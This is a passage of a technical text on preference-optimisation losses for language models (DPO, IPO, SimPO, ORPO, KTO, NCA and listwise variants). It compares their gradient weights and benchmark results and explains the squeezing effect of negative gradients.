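The factor $\beta$ appears twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the sigmoid. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels the multiplier because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which removes most of the effect of any constant factor that all the weights share. $\beta$ therefore matters mainly inside the sigmoid, where a smaller value lets the margin grow further before the weight drops.

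When the chosen and rejected responses have equal and opposite weights and begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly, because each token has the same context in both responses. The training signal therefore comes only from the first differing token onwards.

### A target for the margin: IPO

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times and prefer the first with probability $p$. Averaged over their choices, DPO's weight on the first response is $\beta(p - \sigma(m))$, which reaches zero when the model's preference probability $\sigma(m)$ equals $p$. For $p = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this requires a margin of about 11 before scaling by $\beta$. But most preference data contain only one label per pair, so $p$ is effectively 1 and the weight stays above zero at any finite margin.

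*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an answer to this tendency to overfit. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The weight on the chosen response is $1/\beta - 2\Delta$, and the rejected response again has the opposite weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target margin is 5, so the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has reached it and gets no weight. Above the target the signs flip. At a margin of 8, the chosen response has a weight of −6 and the rejected one +6, so the update reduces the margin. With mixed labels the target margin is smaller, for example 2.5 when $p = 0.75$.

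IPO's weight starts at 10 in this example and DPO's at 0.05, but this difference in scale matters little in practice. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the same learning rate worked best for both. The formulas give starting weights of 0.0015 for DPO and 1,000 for IPO in those two runs, but Adam and a cap on the gradient's size offset the difference. The best $\beta$ for IPO was 0.001, which sets the target margin at 500, so the sign flip may have had little effect in that run.

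### A hard stop: SLiC

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, $\max(0, \delta - \Delta)$, where the margin $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. The weights are +1 on the chosen response and −1 on the rejected one until the margin reaches $\delta$, and zero after that. SLiC also adds an ordinary fine-tuning term, which continues to raise the probability of its target responses when the hinge weights are zero.

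The hinge can also use DPO's margin, and in the form $\max(0, 1-m)$ it makes the three shapes easy to compare. The table gives each method's weight relative to its own starting value, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Margin $\Delta$ | DPO | IPO | Hinge on DPO's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.24 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.36 | −2 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.09 | −5 | 0 |

When the model strongly prefers the rejected response, IPO gives the pair more weight as the error grows, DPO gives it slightly more weight, and the hinge loss gives it the same weight as any other pair that hasn't reached the target margin. A wrong label that contradicts the model's preference looks the same as a real error, so IPO also gives the most weight to the labelling errors that contradict it most strongly.

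### Dividing by length: SimPO

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can gain or lose more of it than a short one. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the average per token instead. With $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the lengths, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

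*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as DPO with the reference model set to a constant, plus length normalisation and an offset $\gamma$. The offset delays the fading of the weight, which falls to half its maximum only when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$.

Each token of the chosen response has a weight of $\beta(1-\sigma(m))/n_w$, where $m$ is now everything inside SimPO's sigmoid. If $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1, the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both average a log-probability of −1 per token, then $m = -1$. The weights are +0.0146 on each chosen token and −0.0073 on each rejected one. The total weights on the two responses are still equal and opposite, but the weights on a shared opening no longer cancel. Here the net weight on each token of the opening is positive, and it would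 be negative if the chosen response were the longer of the two.

Without a reference model, the margin doesn't start at zero. If the model already gives the chosen response a much higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, that pair has a small weight from the first training step.

### Dividing by 1 − P: ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also averages over tokens and also has no reference model. Hong and colleagues define $P$ as the length-normalised probability of a response, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the odds as $P/(1-P)$. Their loss adds a comparison of odds to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response:

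$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

The gradient of the log-odds is $\nabla \log P/(1-P)$. The comparison therefore adds a weight of $\lambda(1-\sigma(m))/(1-P_w)$ to the chosen response and $-\lambda(1-\sigma(m))/(1-P_l)$ to the rejected one. These weights differ in size unless the two responses are equally probable.

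When $P_w = 0.4$ and $P_l = 0.6$, the model prefers the rejected response. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the comparison term gives a weight of +0.115 to the chosen response and −0.173 to the rejected one. The fine-tuning term adds +1 to the chosen response, for a total of +1.115. ORPO with this setting is therefore mostly SFT, with a modest negative weight on the rejected response.

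Dividing by $1-P$ amplifies the gradient most for responses the model already finds probable, because the factor $1/(1-P)$ is close to 1 when $P$ is low and grows as $P$ approaches 1. Hong and colleagues instead write that the division amplifies the gradient when the probability is low.

### Responses without a partner: KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. It needs only a label of good or bad for each response. It compares the response's log-ratio $a$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Let $u$ be $\beta(a - z_0)$ for a good response and $\beta(z_0 - a)$ for a bad one, so that $u$ is positive when the response is on the right side of the reference point. The size of the weight is then

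$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$$

with a plus sign for good responses and a minus sign for bad ones. As *SynPO* (2025) notes, the two kinds can have different multipliers, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$. A developer with ten good examples for every bad one could use them to restore the balance. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that KTO's own evaluation kept them equal.

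With $\beta = 0.1$, both multipliers at 1 and the reference point at 0, KTO gives a good response with a log-ratio of +2 a weight of +0.0248, and a bad response with a log-ratio of −3 a weight of −0.0244. The weight is largest in magnitude, at 0.025, when the response is exactly at the reference point, and shrinks in both directions. If training has made a bad response far more probable, with a log-ratio of +30, KTO gives it a weight of only −0.0045, whereas DPO would give it −0.095 if it were paired with a chosen response at 0. KTO's small weights far from the reference point limit the effect of mislabelled examples that the model does not fit, but they equally limit the correction of serious mistakes.

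### The weights side by side

In the table, $m$ is the quantity inside each method's sigmoid. The weights for SimPO and ORPO apply to each token's log-probability, so they include the response lengths.

| Method | Weight on the chosen response | Weight on the rejected response | When it fades | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ | $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ | Gradually, as the margin grows | Yes |
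| IPO | $1/\beta - 2\Delta$ | $-(1/\beta - 2\Delta)$ | Zero at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$, reversed beyond it | Yes |
| SLiC (hinge term) | $1$ | $-1$ | At once, when the margin reaches $\delta$ | No |
| SimPO | $\beta(1-\sigma(m))/n_w$ | $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))/n_l$ | Gradually, later for a larger $\gamma$ | No |
| ORPO | $\left[1 + \lambda\frac{1-\sigma(m)}{1-P_w}\right]/n_w$ | $-\lambda\frac{1-\sigma(m)}{1-P_l}/n_l$ | Gradually, except for the 1 from fine-tuning | No |
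| KTO | $\lambda_w\beta\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ | $-\lambda_l\beta\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ | On both sides of the reference point | Yes |

### A fixed margin and free probabilities

Like the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation, DPO, IPO, SimPO and the hinge term of SLiC constrain only the gap between the two responses' scores. In the four-cities example, suppose Canberra is chosen and Sydney is rejected, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.237 and 0.644. A model that gives each of them 0.458 has a margin of 1 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, a DPO loss of 0.644. A model that gives each of them 0.05 and puts the remaining 90% on Melbourne and Perth has the same margin and the same loss.

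This seems to conflict with a theorem in the DPO paper. The paper calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and it proves that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that a language model can express as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof relies on probabilities summing to 1, which prevents all the log-ratios at a prompt from rising or falling together. So if annotators had compared every city with every other, the margins would determine all four probabilities.

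Preference data usually contain one pair of responses per prompt, out of a very large number of possible responses. The probabilities of both responses in the pair can therefore rise or fall together, while the total probability of the unlabelled responses changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The outcome for a real model depends on its current probabilities and on how its parameters link one response to another.

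ORPO's comparison term depends only on the ratio of the two responses' odds, but its fine-tuning term directly raises the chosen response's probability. KTO compares each response with a reference point rather than with a paired response, so its loss depends on each response's own log-ratio.

### Comparing the variants with fixed settings

Most of the papers that introduced these methods reported an improvement over DPO, but each used its own models, data and amount of tuning. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with 20 variants in one codebase, running each five times. The training data were pairs of responses that the model had generated for grade-school maths problems. The scores are the percentage of test problems solved.

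| Variant | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 |

After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. These tests are weaker than they look because a bug fed the data to every run in the same order, and in 12 of the 20 variants the final loss was identical across all five runs. Li fixed the bug and retrained a few methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2 and DPO 49.1, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs, so the conclusion that no variant is better than DPO may be too strong.

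SimPO's result is probably due in part to its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best values of $\beta$ were between 0.5 and 20. With Li's values, the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is 0.62 when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities. It is still 0.60 when the chosen response's average is higher by 1, which is a large difference per token. Because the weight barely decreases, the method resembles the constant-weight baseline that repeated "when".

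Yet the same settings scored highest at 7B, where Li trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. SimPO scored 85.8, DPO 83.9, IPO 81.4, KTO 80.2 and SFT 76.4. Much of the difference between SimPO and SFT was due to formatting. More lenient answer parsing lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, leaving them at about 81 and 80. The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5B, five methods that differed by up to 19.3 points on the grade-school problems were within 0.54 points of each other on a harder maths benchmark.

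*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that none of the variants was best overall on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. ORPO did best on several benchmarks when training started from base models, but the ranking varied by benchmark when training started from instruction-tuned models.

### Comparing them after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and in most cases several learning rates. Every run started from an SFT model. To make ORPO comparable, they dropped its fine-tuning term and put a $\beta$ in front of the log-odds. They also tested four pointwise losses, which score each response separately instead of taking the difference between the two. One is noise contrastive alignment, the classification-style loss of Chen, He and colleagues. The eight methods did not include KTO or SLiC.

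The first two columns of results are win rates, judged by a GPT model, on difficult user requests (the ArenaHard benchmark) and on summaries of Reddit posts. The last two are average scores over six maths benchmarks.

| Method | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.6 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 19.0 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
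| IPO | 19.1 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | 20.9 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Pointwise losses, range | 13.5–17.3 | 87.2–92.6 | 28.4–29.4 | 30.8–31.0 |

The four pairwise methods score similarly on every benchmark. Their confidence intervals on ArenaHard extend about two points either side and overlap, and SimPO, the best there, is the worst of the four on maths. The hyperparameter search wasn't perfectly even, since SimPO had only one learning rate on the 8B model. Still, a fading logistic weight, a squared target, length normalisation and division by $1-P$ gave similar results once each method had a suitable $\beta$. For DPO on the 8B model, a suitable $\beta$ was 0.003, far below the usual 0.1.

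Removing ORPO's permanent positive weight made a bigger difference than any of these. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark that uses a model as judge. Standard ORPO scored 14.8% when applied to the base model and 13.4% when applied after a separate SFT stage. Keeping the SFT stage but dropping the fine-tuning term from the loss raised the score to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Once the model has learned to copy good answers, the extra +1 on the chosen response appears to interfere with learning from the comparison.

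The clearest division is between pairwise and pointwise losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on ArenaHard. Only one of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gives a result this lopsided, so a permutation test gave $p = 0.014$, the smallest value it can produce. On the 3B model, the differences were mixed or absent.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise losses outperform pointwise ones because they leave the average score at each prompt free. A pairwise loss pushes the chosen and rejected scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the pushes at each prompt sum to zero. A pointwise loss keeps raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected one separately, even when they are already in the right order, so it also changes the average. This may use up capacity the model could have used for pairs it still ranks wrongly.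 The model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and neither kind of loss works well on very hard ones, which would explain why the gap appears mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. This is still a hypothesis, supported by experiments with tiny networks, and it applies to training on fixed sets of pairs rather than training that keeps sampling new responses.

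## Weights over more than two candidate responses

Preference pairs often come from longer lists of responses. The UltraFeedback dataset has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response from 0 to 10. To train with DPO, developers commonly pair the highest-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random, and discard the remaining two along with the ratings. A softmax over the whole list can use all four responses and their ratings.

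### Target share minus current share

Give each of the $K$ responses to a prompt its DPO score, $s_i = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x))$. A softmax turns the scores into shares of the list, and another turns the rewards $r_i$ into target shares:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{s_j}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the targets favour the best response. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log P_i$. As with next-token logits, the derivative of $\log P_i$ with respect to $s_k$ is $\mathbb{1}[i=k] - P_k$. Multiplying by $q_i$ and adding over the list gives $q_k - P_k$, because the targets sum to 1. The weight on response $k$ is therefore

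$$w_k = \beta\,(q_k - P_k)$$

Both sets of shares sum to 1, so the weights sum to zero.

Suppose a model has four answers to a question about Australia's capital, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | Target share | Starting share | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | +0.56 |
| "Canberra, or maybe Sydney." | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| "Sydney." | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
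| "Melbourne." | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.21 |

The shares start out equal because the model is still identical to the reference model, so every score is 0. A response's share measures how much its probability has changed since then relative to the other responses, not how often the model writes it.

The hedged answer is better than the two wrong ones, but its weight is negative at first. A response starts with a positive weight only if $e^{r_i/\alpha}$ is above the list's average, which here requires a reward of at least 1.82. This threshold is higher than the mean reward of 1 because the exponential gives the best answer a large influence on the average. At $\alpha = 10$ the hedged answer's weight would be almost zero.

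If the four scores could move independently with a step size of 1, the hedged answer's weight would turn positive at the seventh step. Its score would then rise back towards its starting value of 0, and the four scores would settle at 2, 0, −1 and −1, which are the rewards minus their mean. A real run that goes through the data only once or twice may stop while the hedged answer's score is still below 0.

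### InfoNCA

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen and colleagues call this objective InfoNCA and derive it from the problem of identifying which of $K$ responses came from the ideal model $\pi^*$, the reference model tilted towards high rewards, when the other $K-1$ came from the reference model. The target share of response $i$ is the probability that it came from the ideal model, which is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$, and hence to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained model gives the current shares when $\beta = 1$, and other values of $\beta$ rescale the scores. The derivation assumes that the responses came from the reference model, but those in UltraFeedback came from various other models.

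DPO is a special case. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the best response's target approaches 1 and the others' approach 0. With only two responses, this gives the DPO loss. At a temperature above 0, even the two-response version behaves differently. For rewards of 3 and 1 at $\alpha = 1$, the better response has a target share of 0.88, so its weight reaches zero when the two scores differ by 2. DPO would keep pushing them apart. (The InfoNCA loss does not reach 0 at its best solution, as the paper states, but stops at the entropy of the targets, 0.67 for the four answers above.)

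With one chosen response, which has a target of 1, and three rejected responses, the weights start at +0.75 for the chosen response and −0.25 for each rejected one. The rejected responses' weights soon become uneven, because each is minus that response's current share. The rejected response that has gained the most probability relative to the reference model therefore gets the largest negative weight, without anyone having to select hard negatives.

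### NCA

Like DPO, InfoNCA constrains only the gaps between scores. Chen and colleagues propose a second objective, NCA, which scores each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K\left[q_i\log\sigma(s_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-s_i)\right]$$

The guessing game now has one response at a time and a yes-or-no question: did it come from the ideal model or from the reference model? Differentiating gives a weight of

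$$w_i = \beta\left[q_i\,(1-\sigma(s_i)) - \frac{\sigma(s_i)}{K}\right]$$

At the start, when every $\sigma(s_i)$ is 0.5, these weights are half of InfoNCA's. After that, each weight depends only on the response's own score and reaches zero at the target score, $s_i = \log(Kq_i)$. The targets for the four answers are 1.18, −0.82, −1.82 and −1.82. "Canberra." ends up 3.24 times as probable as under the reference model, the hedged answer 0.44 times, and each wrong answer 0.16 times.

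The gaps are the same as InfoNCA's, but NCA also fixes the level so that the four multiples average 1. If all four scores then fell by 5, "Canberra." would have a weight of +0.79 under NCA and still zero under InfoNCA. NCA constrains absolute likelihood in the sense that it resists such a fall, but it can't rule one out, since updates on other responses also move the shared parameters. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), a study of offline training for reasoning, uses NCA throughout and uses its separate terms to analyse each response's gradient on its own.

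For a chosen and a rejected response, the targets become 1 and 0. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that the chosen score then has a finite optimum at $\log 2$, while the loss keeps pushing the rejected score down. At that optimum, the chosen response's probability would double with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in a code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it would have to grow by a factor of $2^{100}$, so the upper limit is loose. The $\log\sigma(s_w)$ term keeps the chosen response's probability from collapsing. The guide credits this to the penalties on high scores, but those penalties push the probability down.

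In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO by training models from 2023 on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. DPO made the chosen responses less probable, while NCA made them more probable. On eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks, a 7B Mistral model averaged 24.5 before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Most of NCA's lead over DPO came from two sets of simple word problems, and NCA did worse than DPO on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The larger Mixtral 8×7B averaged 56.3 before training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. In maths tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, however, NCA scored slightly below DPO.

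### Accepted and rejected sets

Target shares depend on the exact size of the rewards, and a reward model's scores can be noisy. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, a paper first titled SWEPO, use the scores mainly to sort responses into two sets. Those above the list's mean reward form the accepted set $\mathcal{Y}^+$ and the rest the rejected set. The loss is the negative logarithm of the accepted set's total share:

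$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{Y}^+}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{s_j}}$$

If $P_+$ is that total share, a rejected response has a weight of $-\beta P_i$ and an accepted one has a weight of $+\beta P_i(1-P_+)/P_+$. The accepted responses split the upward push in proportion to their current shares, and the loss is the same whichever of them gains. The rejected shares have no target above zero, and as in DPO, the weights shrink but never reach zero.

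In the example, only "Canberra." is above the mean of 1. The hedged answer starts with the same weight as the wrong answers, −0.25. If its reward were 2, it would be above the new mean of 1.25 and its weight would be +0.25. Under InfoNCA, the same change would move its weight from −0.14 to almost exactly zero. The set version is therefore insensitive to small errors in the rewards except near the mean, where a small error can reverse the sign of a response's weight.

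A weighted variant restores some of the reward information. Inside the loss, it adds a multiple of each reward's distance from the mean to the response's score, so that unusually good and unusually bad responses have more influence. The paper's main text uses the absolute distance, but one of its appendices uses the signed distance. For rewards of 3, 2, 0 and 0 and a multiplier of 1, the absolute distance gives starting weights of +0.34, +0.13, −0.24 and −0.24. The signed distance gives only +0.05, +0.02, −0.03 and −0.03, because it raises the scores of good responses and lowers those of bad ones, as if the model had already learned most of the ordering.

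### Negatives without annotators

Training on a list of responses requires neither ratings nor a reward model if the correct response is known and the others are easy to produce. In *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) treat the human-written text as the chosen response and create up to 11 negatives for it. They sample continuations from the model, take continuations from other prompts, replace 15% of the text's tokens with the model's guesses, or cut the text off at a random point. The loss is the list softmax with a target of 1 on the human text. As in noise-contrastive estimation, no one judges whether the negatives are bad.

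The method can also rank the negatives automatically by how similar their embeddings are to the human text's (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content). The ranked loss applies one softmax to the whole list, another to the list without its top response, and so on. For four ranked responses with equal shares, the total weights are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08 (times $\beta$). The second-ranked response therefore has a positive weight from the start, unlike in a single softmax with one correct answer.

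In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, most of the improvement came from ranking the negative responses. They fine-tuned OpenLlama-3B on instructions and had GPT-3.5 compare its answers with the human ones. The model won 52.2% of comparisons after ordinary training and 55.5% after DPO with a single, deliberately unhelpful negative from GPT-3.5. With 11 of its own samples as negatives, it won 56.0%, and 64.3% when the loss also ranked them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger number of negatives explains the advantage over DPO, but without ranking the advantage is only half a percentage point, and the two methods also used different kinds of negatives.

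On Wikipedia text, with negatives taken from other passages, the method had a lower win rate than ordinary training, 45.5% against 50.8%. It did better than ordinary training, at 53.8%, only after the two models' parameters were averaged with 90% of the weight on the ordinarily trained model.

### The same softmax in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already produces lists, because the model samples a group of responses to each prompt. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the list softmax to these groups, measuring how much each response's probability has changed relative to the model that sampled it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses nearly the same update. Each response's weight is again its target share minus its current share. The weights can't exceed 1 in size, and they shrink to zero as the model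 reaches the targets, even if training reuses the same samples for several steps. Common group-based methods instead weight a response by its reward minus the group's mean reward, which would give the hedged answer a weight of zero at the start.

To test the shared normaliser, Qu and colleagues kept the targets but removed the softmax over the group, so that each response's log-probability was weighted by its target share. The four answers would then have weights of +0.81, +0.11, +0.04 and +0.04, with none negative. Without the softmax, the performance of a 1.7B Qwen3 model on maths problems dropped severely. Because the targets were unchanged, the drop came from losing the current shares that the softmax subtracts.

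### What extra candidates gain over pairs

On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues always included the best response and varied how many others the list contained. Going from two responses to four raised the average score of InfoNCA and NCA on two chat benchmarks from 81.9 to 83.5 out of 100. InfoNCA with four responses also beat ordinary DPO on both benchmarks. But a simpler method using the same data, DPO with the best response paired separately with each of the other three, did about as well with human raters. They preferred it to ordinary DPO 58.1% of the time, compared with 56.9% for InfoNCA and 59.4% for NCA. DPO trained on all six possible pairs did no better than ordinary DPO, with raters preferring it 48.1% of the time.

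Gupta and colleagues trained on the same dataset and got a different ranking. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates.

| Objective | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | ArenaHard, Mistral 7B | ArenaHard, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
| DPO, all pairs | 14.9 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 14.8 |
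| One accepted response against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Accepted set against rejected set | 18.4 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| The same, weighted by deviation | 20.3 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

Here InfoNCA does worse than DPO on a single pair. Adding rejected responses while keeping one accepted response helped in only one of the four columns. The benefit of the set version therefore seems to come from having several good responses as well as several bad ones, and it is clear only on AlpacaEval 2.

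The gains look larger when the model writes its own responses. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with two accepted and two rejected responses per prompt, compared with 40.3% for DPO. But the DPO figure comes from the earlier SimPO paper, so differences in the training data or the reward model could account for part of the gap. In their own runs, Gupta and colleagues found that results improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight.

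Extra responses require more computation, so it is fairer to compare them with extra prompts. With Mistral 7B, the set version trained on 25% of the prompts with four responses each, and DPO trained on 50% with two each, so both used the same number of responses. The set version scored higher on the length-corrected measure. It also beat DPO when both had the same training time. In reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues tried groups of 2 to 32 responses, and the list softmax had its largest advantage over the standard group-based method in the smaller groups.

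## Where probability goes when an output is pushed down

A negative weight on an output always lowers that output's probability. The effect on the other outputs depends on how likely that output was. In the four-city model, pushing down Sydney, the most likely answer, makes Canberra more probable. Pushing down Perth, which the model rarely writes, makes Canberra less probable and Sydney more probable, even though Sydney is also wrong.

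### One step on each city

Each row of the table shows the result of one update with a step size of 1 and a weight of −1 on the log-probability of a single city. The last column gives the entropy, using natural logarithms.

| City pushed down | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.95 |
| Sydney | 0.513 | 0.341 | 0.108 | 0.038 | 1.07 |
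| Canberra | 0.837 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.61 |
| Melbourne | 0.769 | 0.188 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.68 |
| Perth | 0.751 | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.007 | 0.73 |

All four updates are the gradient of $\log p_y$ with its sign reversed, where $y$ is the target:

$$\Delta z_k = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

The term $p_k$ is the same whichever city is the target. It raises every logit, but the most likely city's the most, so it sharpens the distribution. On its own, it would raise Sydney's probability from 0.644 to 0.741 and lower Canberra's from 0.237 to 0.181. The other term subtracts 1 from the target's logit, and the freed probability goes to the other cities in proportion to their existing probabilities.

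When Sydney is the target, the subtraction lowers Sydney from 0.741 to 0.513 and raises Canberra from 0.181 to 0.341, so Canberra regains more than it lost in the sharpening. When Perth is the target, the subtraction frees only 0.013, and Canberra rises only to 0.184. Over the whole step with Perth as the target, Perth loses 0.025 and Sydney gains 0.107, half of which comes from Canberra.

Lowering Perth's logit alone would have raised Canberra's probability slightly. The gradient step lowers it instead because the step moves all four logits. After three steps on Perth, Canberra has fallen further, to 0.06, and Sydney is at 0.92. Perth's probability is then below 0.001, so further steps can barely lower it, but they continue to sharpen the distribution.

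### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this movement of probability towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple classifier with a softmax output, a negative step of any size lowers the target's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other output. This happens because the step lowers the target's logit and raises every other logit, with the largest rise going to the most likely other output. When the target is itself the most likely output, the second most likely output is guaranteed to gain probability, as Canberra was when Sydney was the target.

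When training pushes an output down, how the other outputs change depends on the starting distribution. If all outputs start equally likely, the others gain equally. The more peaked the distribution, the fewer outputs gain, and in extreme cases only the most likely one does. This concentration is stronger when the output pushed down was already unlikely, because lowering it frees little probability to offset the shift toward the most likely outputs. Larger steps strengthen these effects.

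Ren and Sutherland show where the probability goes using a classifier with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, a negative step on one class spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. A negative step on class 11, the most likely, moved probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. A step of the same size on class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, greatly raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens and give nearly all of them tiny probabilities at any given position. A rejected response that the model didn't generate itself will therefore often contain very unlikely tokens.

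### Tracking the missing probability in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by running DPO on the Pythia and Qwen1.5 models from their SFT experiments. They used 5,000 preference pairs each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probabilities of responses that were not in the training pairs, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, good answers to other questions, and random strings of words.

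The probability of the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings, then rephrasings of the chosen response, and finally the chosen response itself. One would expect this order if shared parameters carry each push over to similar text. Since probabilities must sum to 1 and almost all the tracked responses became less likely, something else must have become more likely.

Ren and Sutherland found that the probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position of the chosen response, they took the token to which the model gave the highest probability, and they added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63, which shows that the distributions became more peaked. The chosen response's log-probability had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good or even coherent answer,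 because each is predicted from the chosen response's preceding tokens rather than from the other most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this peaking is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long preference training.

Longer SFT made the later decline steeper. This also fits the theory, because SFT makes the model's distributions more peaked and eventually makes rejected responses less likely. However, the proof covers only a negative push on a single softmax. DPO also applies a positive push to the chosen response, and the two pushes cancel wherever the preceding tokens are identical.

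### Making the rejected response likely first

If the damage comes from pushing down unlikely responses, one remedy is to make them likely beforehand. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. DPO can still push the rejected responses back down, because it gives large weights to pairs that the model cannot tell apart.

They tested this on Qwen1.5 1.8B with two epochs of SFT, and used two language models to compare its answers with those of a model trained in the standard way. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the model trained on both kinds of response.

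| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
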